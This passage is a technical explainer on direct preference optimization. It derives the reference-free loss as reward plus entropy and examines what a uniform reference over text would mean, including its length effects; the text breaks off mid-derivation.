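# Reference-free preference objectives as preference optimization against a uniform prior

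## From preference data to a loss without a reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward responses like the marked ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first trains a separate scoring model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO needs no scoring model, but it still requires a second, frozen language model, usually a copy of the first from before preference training. DPO scores each response by how much more likely it is under the model in training than under the frozen model.

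That frozen copy is called the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses). In 2024 several groups published losses that drop the reference policy and score a response by the log-probability that the model being trained assigns to it. People often describe these reference-free losses as DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. To test that description, we need to derive DPO.

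### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used in some of their experiments, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most such datasets record only a single rater's verdict or the majority's. The data therefore seldom show whether all raters would prefer y_w or only six in ten.

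A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y with tokens t_1 to t_n is the product of the steps:

π(y|x) = π(t_1|x) × π(t_2|x, t_1) × … × π(t_n|x, t_1, …, t_{n−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. No factor exceeds one, so the sum can only fall or stay the same as a response gets longer. For example, if each token has probability 0.6, a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of about −51, and one of 200 tokens has a log-probability of about −102.

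To get from verdicts to numbers, DPO and RLHF both use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability of preferring one response to another as the logistic function of the difference:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because the predicted preferences depend only on this gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

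### From a regularized reward to the DPO loss

RLHF fits a reward function to the pairs by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy π that maximizes, averaged over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The expectation is over responses sampled from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π moves probability onto text that the reference policy makes unlikely. The constant β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-reward answers. The reference is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned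 from demonstrations of good responses and is also the starting point for preference training.

This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy π* maximizes the objective because, for any policy π, the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. So the best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that rises with the reward.

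Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This is the closed-form link between a reward and its optimal policy. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. With the policy in training in the place of π*, the negative log-likelihood of one observed preference is

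L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

and DPO minimizes its average over the dataset. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward: nobody trains it as a separate model, yet it occupies the reward's place in the formula. The substitution costs no generality either. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

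What the reference does is easiest to see at the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains it in terms of odds: where the reference already gives y_w far more probability than y_l, training need not create that preference from scratch, and where the reference leans the other way, training has to overcome its odds. Chen and colleagues give the exact relation. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, perfect optimization yields

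π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose three in four raters prefer y_w, so α/(1 − α) is 3, and the reference model makes y_l 100 times as likely as y_w. With β = 1, the optimal policy shifts the reference's odds toward y_w by a factor of 3, which still leaves y_l about 33 times as likely as y_w. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3^10, or roughly 59,000, which makes y_w about 590 times as likely as y_l. Lowering β therefore gives the raters' preferences more weight relative to the reference.

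### Deleting the reference terms

Now strike π_ref from the DPO loss and keep everything else:

L_plain = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) )

This is the plain reference-free loss. Its implicit reward is β log π(y|x), the scaled log-probability of the response. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, derive it by setting the reference to a "uniform prior U", so the two reference terms are equal and cancel. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the scaled log-probability directly into the Bradley-Terry model and connect the result to a reward objective with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability.

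On any one pair, the two losses differ by a constant inside σ. The plain margin, β log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)), equals the DPO margin plus β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), and that last term stays fixed throughout training. It can still be large enough to reverse the sign. Take these invented log-probabilities for one pair:

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Policy minus reference |
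|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (y_w) | −60 | −70 | +10 |
| Rejected (y_l) | −50 | −52 | +2 |

With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. This implies a 69% probability that y_w wins and a loss of 0.37, so the policy ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure. The plain margin is 0.1 × (−60 + 50) = −1, which implies a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31, so the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by this measure. The two measures disagree because training raised the log-probability of y_w much more than that of y_l, but the policy is still about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely to generate y_l as y_w.

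Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives y_w at least as high a probability as y_l, then a DPO loss of 0.6 or less ensures that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly. This guarantee does not apply to the example because the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly, even though the loss is well under 0.6.

Deleting the reference model changes the size of the gradient on a given pair but not its direction. Both losses raise log π(y_w|x) and lower log π(y_l|x), with a weight of β times σ of the negative margin. In the example, σ is 0.31 under DPO and 0.73 under the plain loss, so the plain loss gives more than twice as much weight to a pair that is mostly settled under DPO. When DPO starts from its own reference policy, every margin is zero at the first step and every pair gets equal weight, whereas the plain loss already gives more weight to the pairs that the supervised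 model ranks wrongly.

### Why researchers remove the reference

One motive for removing the reference model is to save memory and computation. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO keeps two. A reference-free loss needs one. Xu and colleagues object that DPO takes twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning, because it stores two policies, and twice the processing time, because it runs both. Each pair requires four forward passes (two responses through two models), and removing the reference halves that. This saving is a rather weak reason to change the objective, because the reference's log-probabilities never change on a fixed dataset. An engineer can compute them once, store them and unload the reference model before training starts.

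The other motive is the mismatch in the table above. DPO trains a ratio between two models, but users sample from only one of them. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO training, the response with the higher DPO reward also had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Liu and colleagues measured both rankings on held-out pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher in 72% of pairs, while the policy's own probability did so in 49.5%, which is about chance. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the second figure to 60.5%, which fits the role of β in the formula for the optimum.

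The reference terms don't seem to explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues used data with several raters per pair to compute how well a model would rank pairs if it optimized the DPO objective perfectly. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model, the optimal policy would rank 99% of pairs correctly at the median of the β values they tried, while the actual model ranked 42% correctly. So the DPO objective mostly permits the correct ranking even with its reference terms, but actual training falls far short of it. They attribute the shortfall to the DPO loss. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the loss on that pair can become small before the ranking changes, so training seldom corrects it.

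Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure quality, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend using it that way. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and length alone lowers a response's probability. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's output to a baseline's) rose together while the policy was close to the reference, but moved in opposite directions once it was far away. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls removing the reference "a natural reaction" to the mismatch. That description seems fair, but the reaction may not be the right one. Xiao and colleagues describe a second line of research that keeps the reference to make training stable, in some cases updating it during training.

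Three reference-free methods recur in this literature:

- CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which Xu and colleagues built for machine translation, adds a supervised term on the preferred response to the plain loss.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, with a penalty that compares the odds of the two responses.
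- SimPO (simple preference optimization), from Meng and colleagues, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin.

Each of these objectives removes the reference model but also adds something else, so none is the plain loss. Liu and colleagues take these additions as a sign that a method without a reference still needs some other form of regularization. The additions are not obviously the same kind of regularization as what they replace. A table of methods in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists an explicit KL penalty as the regularization in RLHF and a target margin as the regularization in SimPO. A KL penalty limits how far a policy may move from a given distribution, whereas a margin sets how far apart two scores should be and doesn't involve a reference distribution.

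The main justification for DPO is its derivation, which shows that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss also maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty. Deleting the reference terms takes one edit to the training code, but the derivation doesn't cover the shortened loss, so we still need to work out which objective, if any, that loss optimizes.

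## The derivation: dropping the reference means rewarding entropy

The plain reference-free loss does correspond to a regularized reward objective: expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. The proof follows the DPO derivation almost line by line. Suppose that, for a prompt x, the policy chooses from a finite set Y of N responses, so the uniform reference U gives each one the probability 1/N. The entropy of the policy is

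H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

where the sum runs over Y. Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same response, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when all N responses are equally likely.

### A KL penalty toward the uniform reference

Putting U in the place of π_ref in the KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ U) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/(1/N)) = Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x) + log N = log N − H(π)

The log N comes out of the sum because it is the same for every response and the probabilities add up to one. With three possible responses, a policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of 0 and a divergence from U of log 3, or about 1.10. A policy that spreads its probability evenly has an entropy of log 3 and a divergence of 0.

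The KL-regularized objective then becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ U) = E[r(x, y)] + β H(π) − β log N

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A KL penalty toward the uniform reference is therefore an entropy bonus, up to a constant. Xu and colleagues describe the plain loss in terms of a uniform prior, and Liu and colleagues in terms of entropy. On a finite set, the two descriptions are equivalent.

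### The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy

The maximum-entropy objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the DPO solution without the factor π_ref(y|x). To see why it is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x). Then substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

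E[r(x, y)] + β H(π) = E[β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x) − β log π(y|x)] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

As with DPO, only π* attains the maximum, β log Z(x), because by Gibbs' inequality a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The inequality itself takes one line. For any positive t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y|x)/π(y|x) gives

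−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y|x) log(π*(y|x)/π(y|x)) ≤ Σ (π*(y|x) − π(y|x)) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the responses to which π gives some probability. The π terms add up to one and the π* terms to at most one, hence the final step.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then Z is e² + e + 1, or about 11.11, and the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its expected reward is 1.575 and its entropy is 0.832, for a total of 2.41, which equals log Z, as in the proof. Always answering A has a higher expected reward but no entropy, so its total is 2. The uniform policy's total is 1 + 1.10 = 2.10.

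### From the optimal policy to the loss

The rest of the argument is the same substitution that produced DPO. The term β log Z(x) again cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)) = σ(β log π*(y_1|x) − β log π*(y_2|x))

Replace π* with the policy in training, take the negative logarithm for an observed pair, and the result is L_plain, the plain reference-free loss.

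With unlimited data, minimizing this loss recovers π*, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy. The average loss on a pair is then the cross-entropy between the raters' true preference probability and the probability that the policy implies. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two probabilities agree. If they agree on every pair, then β log(π(y_1|x)/π(y_2|x)) equals r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) for every pair, so π(y|x) is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). The only probability distribution that satisfies this is π*.

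Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix to their 2024 paper, starting from the entropy objective. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, credit them with the observation and restate the proof as a foundation for SimPO. An earlier proof may well exist, since researchers have studied maximum-entropy reinforcement learning since at least 2008 and the algebra is the same as DPO's with one factor removed. Çağatan and Akgün's restatement also covers rankings of more than two responses, because the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, also depends only on reward differences, so Z(x) cancels in the same way.

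Çağatan and Akgün title a section "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL", but they derive only the plain loss, without SimPO's length normalization and target margin. They say these two features do not follow from the derivation and are empirical modifications made afterwards.

### Properties that carry over from DPO

Rafailov and colleagues proved several results about how DPO's implicit reward relates to reward functions in general. Each has a counterpart in the reference-free case, and the proofs are short enough to give in full.

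Two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies every exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) removes it. If A, B and C had rewards of 102, 101 and 100, the optimal probabilities would still be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. As in DPO, we can't recover f(x) from comparisons, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

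We can therefore group reward functions into classes whose members differ only by some f(x). Every class contains a function of the form β log π(y|x), where π is a probability distribution. Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any member r gives this function, β log π*(y|x). In the example, log Z is 2.41, so the rewards 2, 1 and 0 become −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the logarithms of the three optimal probabilities. Scoring responses by log-probability can thus represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows.

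That representative is also unique. Suppose β log π(y|x) and β log π′(y|x) differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Summing over Y gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the two policies are the same. Çağatan and Akgün include this proof, which Liu and colleagues left out.

The reference-free case differs from DPO in two small ways. First, Rafailov and colleagues have to assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, since otherwise the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is undefined. A uniform reference on a finite set always does. Second, the plain implicit reward can never be positive, because no probability exceeds one, whereas DPO's implicit reward is positive for any response that the trained policy makes more likely than the reference does.

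### The same rewards with a different reference

With the same rewards and β, the reference policy could instead strongly favor the worst response, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The DPO optimum multiplies these probabilities by e², e and 1 and then normalizes, which gives 0.408, 0.150 and 0.442. C remains the most likely response even with perfect training and unlimited data, although it is the least likely under the uniform reference.

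This policy's implicit rewards are 1.41, 0.41 and −0.59. The gaps between neighboring responses are exactly 1, as under the plain loss. Both optimal policies therefore predict the same human preferences and fit the data equally well, and differ only in the text they produce.

The following table varies β while keeping the rewards fixed. Each cell lists the optimal probabilities of A, B and C.

| β | Uniform reference | Reference (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
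|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | >0.999, <0.001, <0.001 | >0.999, <0.001, <0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.780, 0.106, 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408, 0.150, 0.442 |
| 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.118, 0.107, 0.775 |
| 100 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 0.102, 0.101, 0.798 |

When β is small, the choice of reference hardly matters, and both policies give A almost every time. As β grows, exp(r(x, y)/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the optimum approaches the reference policy in DPO and the uniform distribution under the plain loss. A language model with a uniform distribution would produce every possible string with equal probability, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Raising β is therefore cautious in DPO, where at worst it returns the supervised model unchanged, but in the reference-free objective it moves the optimum toward noise.

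*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves both of DPO's limits, assuming every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The paper also simulates a case with three responses whose reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With a large β, the trained policy settled close to the reference, and with β = 0.00001 it put nearly all its probability on the best response.

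They regard the collapse onto a single response as a defect. They would prefer a small β to produce a policy whose odds match the raters', so that if 73% of raters prefer A to B, the policy gives A 73% of the probability that the two share. The plain loss has this optimum at β = 1. In the table, 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) is 0.73. Hu and colleagues use that loss in their own method. Its supervised term, log(1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)), is the plain loss with β = 1 written differently, and they add a separate penalty for departing from the reference policy.

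In DPO, β balances the raters' preferences against the reference. The plain loss has no reference, so β only makes the optimal distribution sharper or flatter, without changing how the responses rank by probability. The optimum at any β is the optimum at β = 1 with each probability raised to the power 1/β and then normalized.

These limits describe optima, which a training run may not approach. Liu and colleagues got their best results from the plain loss at β = 100, and their sample answer is a wordy but coherent flatbread recipe rather than a random string.

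### What survives and what is lost

The plain loss is still the maximum-likelihood loss for a policy that optimizes a definite objective, and that objective still has a closed-form solution. In this solution, a response with a higher reward always gets a higher probability, whatever the value of β. With the skewed reference in the example, DPO's solution has this property only when β is below about 0.48. So at the level of population optima, dropping the reference does remove the mismatch between reward and probability that motivated researchers to drop it.

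What no longer holds is the link to RLHF with the supervised model as the anchor. To see exactly what has changed, rewrite the entropy objective with the supervised model back in it:

E[r(x, y)] + β H(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log π_ref(y|x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the ordinary KL-regularized objective with an extra reward of −β log π_ref(y|x) for each response. This extra reward is larger for responses with lower probability under the reference model, and it exactly offsets the penalty for moving toward them. In the three-response example, it adds 2.30 to the rewards of A and B but only 0.22 to C's. This helps here because the reference model gives C too much probability.

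However, a supervised model is usually right to give gibberish a low probability. Replace C with 1,000 junk responses, each with a reward of 0, and keep β = 1. The maximum-entropy policy now gives A a probability of only 0.7% and the junk about 99% in total, because there are many junk responses and a uniform reference gives each one the same weight as a good answer. Suppose instead that a reference policy gives A and B 49.5% each and all the junk together 1%. The KL-regularized optimum then gives A 73% and the junk 0.2%. A reference policy that has learned from real text already makes junk unlikely. Without it, the policy would have to learn this from the preference data, one comparison at a time.

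Rafailov and colleagues' reason for the KL penalty also no longer applies. They wanted to keep the policy near the text on which the reward was accurate, and entropy doesn't depend on where that text lies. Çağatan and Akgün make a related point about reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. When the policy drifts away from the supervised model, a KL term pulls it back, whereas an entropy term raises the effective reward of any response whose probability shrinks. They conclude that the entropy term provides no comparable restoring force, though more precisely it pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution, which does little to keep the model writing sensible text.

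A loss can be derived from assumptions that have nothing to do with why it works. Hu and colleagues make this point by deriving the DPO loss a second time, without a reward function or RLHF objective, from a Gaussian model of the policy's and the reference's response odds. The Gaussian assumption is implausible for yes-or-no preferences, but it still produces the DPO loss. Similarly, the entropy derivation identifies the optimum of the plain loss under certain conditions, but it gives no reason to think that entropy is the right thing to reward in a language model.

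### Conditions for the equivalence

The proof relies on four assumptions. The most familiar is the Bradley-Terry model, but some patterns of preference don't fit any reward function. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The plain loss is still minimized by giving all three equal probability, but that policy predicts an even split on every pair and doesn't maximize any reward the raters actually have. Minimizing the DPO loss on the same data gives the reference policy.

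The proof also assumes an unrestricted policy class, meaning that the model can represent any distribution over Y and that training finds the best one. Real models have limited capacity, and their training involves early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Hu and colleagues prove that under such constraints, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective can have different optima. In a simulation, they added the same penalty to both. The two trained policies were nearly identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

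The plain loss has the same problem, as a variant of the three-response example shows. Suppose the model can't distinguish B from C and has to give them equal probabilities. Reward plus entropy is then highest when A has a probability of 0.691. The plain loss is lowest at 0.675 if the data contain equal numbers of A–B and A–C comparisons, and at 0.763 if A–C comparisons are nine times as common. The reward objective averages over the responses the policy produces, while the loss averages over the pairs in the dataset. If the model can represent π*, then π* minimizes the loss for either mix of pairs. Otherwise, the minimizer depends on the mix.

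The data must also cover all the responses. The argument above assumed data on every pair, but a chain of comparisons connecting all the responses is enough, because comparing A with B and B with C also determines the odds of A against C. If raters compare only A with B, the plain loss fixes their odds at e to 1 but does not determine the probability of C. DPO has the same gap because its loss contains the reference only through the pairs in the data. With the skewed reference, it would also leave the probability of C undetermined, although the KL-regularized objective sets it to 0.442. Hu and colleagues note that some public datasets have just two responses per prompt. Such data fix at most one ratio of probabilities for each prompt, and the rest of the policy depends on its starting point and on how the network generalizes.

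The remaining assumption is that Y is finite. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Çağatan and Akgün state it, and their algebra requires only that Z(x) be finite. The uniform reading does require a finite Y, because the probability 1/N and the constant log N both depend on N, the number of possible responses.

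## What a uniform distribution over text would be

For text, it isn't obvious what N should be, and descriptions of the uniform reference differ on what it is uniform over. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one method as replacing the reference model with "a uniform prior distribution". The AI chip maker Cerebras documents the reference-free option in its DPO code as an implicit reference model that gives all responses equal probability. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls SimPO's implicit reference uniform over the vocabulary, which is a set of tokens rather than responses.

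A response is a string of tokens. "Uniform" could mean that every finite string has the same weight, that every string up to a maximum length has the same weight, or that every next token has the same probability. The choice changes the optimal policy, and choosing equal token probabilities also changes the loss. Except where we name a source, the calculations below are our own.

### Equal weight on every finite string

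There are infinitely many finite strings, because adding a token to any string makes a longer one. Suppose each string had the same probability p. If p is positive, the probabilities add up to infinity, and if p is zero, they add up to zero. Probabilities must add up to one, so no uniform distribution over all finite strings exists.

The maximum-entropy optimum is undefined for the same reason. If all rewards lie between −B and B, every term in Z(x) = Σ exp(r(x, y)/β) is at least exp(−B/β). The sum has infinitely many terms, so it is infinite for every β > 0, and the formula for the optimal policy does not give a probability distribution.

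The objective itself has no maximum, so a different formula wouldn't help. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over N strings has an entropy of log N. If every reward is at least −B, the policy's expected reward plus β times its entropy is at least −B + β log N, which grows without limit as N increases. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10, β is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a common size. Always giving the best possible response scores 10. Writing 20 tokens chosen uniformly at random scores at least −10 + 0.1 × 20 × log 32,000, or about 10.7, and each additional token raises that minimum.

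DPO avoids this problem because its partition function, Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), is an average of exp(r(x, y)/β) under the reference policy, so it can't exceed exp(B/β). The derivation works for infinitely many strings because their reference probabilities sum to one.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, covers the general problem. A globally normalized model gives every string a score and divides it by the sum of the scores of all strings. The scores are called normalizable if that sum is finite. According to the notes, under certain assumptions no algorithm can decide in general whether it is. The maximum-entropy optimum is a globally normalized model with exp(r(x, y)/β) as the score.

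Unbounded rewards could make the sum finite, but only if they fell very steeply with length. There are |V|^n strings of n tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size, so a reward that depended only on length would have to fall by more than about β log|V| for each added token. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 1.04 per token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then prefer 20 tokens of gibberish to 40 by a billion to one, which is hard to believe.

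Language models avoid the infinite sum by choosing one token at a time and stopping when they choose an end token, but the probabilities of their finite strings can still add up to less than one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives an example with two tokens, a and b. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it writes b forever. The probabilities of all the finite strings add up to only one third, and the rest belongs to strings that never end. DPO's partition function would remain finite even with this model as the reference, because the reference probabilities only need to add up to at most one.

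No error would show up in training because the uniform reference doesn't exist. The plain loss uses the probabilities of two strings at a time, and the model can compute both, so the code runs normally. Only the interpretation of the loss as reward plus entropy is invalid.

### Equal weight up to a maximum length

A maximum length repairs the interpretation. Real systems have one anyway: Çağatan and Akgün, for example, cap responses at 53 tokens in their reinforcement-learning experiments. If a response can have at most L tokens, then

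N = 1 + |V| + |V|² + … + |V|^L

The uniform reference gives each of the N strings a probability of 1/N, and Z(x) is finite. The plain loss is then equivalent to the maximum-entropy objective, as Liu and colleagues proved.

The drawback of this repair is that N is enormous and almost all of the strings are junk. Junk can dominate the optimal policy by number alone, even when raters clearly dislike it. If we add 10,000 junk responses with a reward of −2 each to the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, raters prefer A to any given junk response 98% of the time. Each junk response adds e^(−2), or 0.135, to Z, so together they add 1,353, compared with 11.1 for A, B and C. The optimal policy therefore gives junk a 99.2% probability and A only 0.5%.

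Lowering β to 0.1 fixes this example by reducing the junk's share to less than one in a trillion. Text is much harder because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 positions gives about e^1037 strings. For a single good response to be as likely as all the junk combined, its reward must exceed the junk's by about 1037β. The following table shows this gap for several values of β.

| β | Reward gap needed | Odds at which raters must prefer the good response |
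|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,037 | about 10^450 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 104 | about 10^45 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 32,000 to 1 |

No realistic dataset could establish the odds in the first two rows. Even the odds in the last row would require tens of thousands of comparisons between good text and gibberish, and preference datasets contain almost none, because both responses in a pair usually come from a competent model. Liu and colleagues got their best results from the plain loss at β = 100, where the gap would have to be over 100,000. Their model still wrote coherent text, so the optimum of the entropy objective poorly describes what training produced.

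The requirement is slightly weaker if there are many good responses. If good text averages one nat of entropy per token (a nat is the natural-log unit of entropy), there are roughly e^100 good 100-token responses, and the gap falls to about 937β. In DPO, only the total probability that the reference gives to junk strings matters, not how many there are.

The supervised model already has a gap of this size when preference training begins. The probabilities of e^1037 strings can add up to at most one, so their average is at most e^(−1037), and the average log-probability of a string is −1037 or lower. A sensible 100-token response at −1 nat per token has a log-probability of −100. If we read β log π(y|x) as the reward, the starting model therefore scores this response at least 937β above typical junk. Preference training doesn't have to learn this gap from comparisons, but the plain loss has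 no term that preserves it. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that discarding the reference model may remove useful knowledge about the structure of language.

Equal weight on all strings also makes long strings far more likely than short ones overall, even though each individual string is equally likely. Each additional position multiplies the number of strings by 32,000, so more than 99.99% of them have exactly the maximum length. If every response had the same reward, the maximum-entropy policy would almost always write until it reached that length.

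We can see the same thing token by token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* proves that any distribution over finite strings can be written as a series of next-token distributions. The probability of stopping after a prefix is the probability of that prefix as a complete string, divided by the total probability of all strings that begin with it. For the uniform reference with a cap of 100 tokens, the stopping probability after 99 tokens is 1 in 32,001, because one string ends there and 32,000 continue. It is about one in a billion after 98 tokens and about e^(−1037) at the start.

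Çağatan and Akgün encountered this preference for length when they trained with an entropy bonus. They note that a policy can trivially increase the entropy term by writing longer responses, so they divide the term by length. Without this division, if the log-probability averages −1 nat per token, a 120-token response receives a bonus of 120β and a 100-token response receives 100β, regardless of content. A KL penalty largely offsets this effect because the reference policy's log-probability also falls with each token.

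### Equal probability for every next token

The per-token uniform reference chooses every token, including the end token, with probability 1/|V|, where |V| now counts the end token. The probability of a response is therefore

π_ref(y|x) = |V|^(−|y|)

where |y| is its number of tokens, again including the end token. This is a proper distribution over infinitely many strings, with no maximum length. At every step the chance of stopping is the same, so the process ends with probability one.

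Each extra token makes a particular string 32,000 times less likely, but the number of possible strings grows by almost the same factor. Typical draws are therefore long. The average is 32,000 tokens, and only about 0.3% of draws end within the first 100 tokens.

Substituting this reference into the DPO margin gives

β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) + β log|V| (|y_w| − |y_l|)

The first two terms are the plain margin. The last term is zero only when both responses have the same length, so the plain loss is not DPO with a per-token uniform reference. The partition function can't absorb the difference, because the difference depends on the response.

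If a preferred response has 100 tokens and a rejected response has 120, each averaging −1 nat per token under the policy, the plain margin is −100β + 120β = +20β. The extra term is 10.37β × (−20), or about −207β, which brings the margin to about −187β. With β = 0.1, the policy ranks the pair correctly under the plain loss, with a margin of 2 and an implied probability of 88% that the preferred response wins. Under DPO with the per-token uniform reference, the margin is −18.7 and that probability is less than one in 100 million.

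A large negative margin means that the policy is still far from this loss's optimum, not that the loss favors the longer response. At the optimum, a 100-token response is e^207 times as likely as a 120-token response with the same reward. The plain loss would make them equally likely.

The gradient weight, σ of the negative margin, also differs for this pair, at 0.12 under the plain loss and almost exactly 1 with the per-token uniform reference. If raters had preferred the longer response, the weights would be 0.88 and almost 0. With the per-token uniform reference, the policy would therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the shorter response won. The plain loss, starting from the same policy, would give more weight to pairs in which the longer response won.

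Length differences in real data are large enough for this to matter. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports that preferred responses in the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. With β = 0.1, a gap of 3.9 tokens adds about 4 to the margin, which alone implies a 98% chance that the longer response is preferred. The standard deviation of the lengths is about 74 tokens, so many pairs probably differ by much more than this, in either direction, and for those pairs the length term would outweigh everything else in the loss.

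This calculation is also a problem for the claim that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference. Wu and colleagues put a uniform distribution U into the DPO loss and obtain the plain margin minus

γ = β(log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x))

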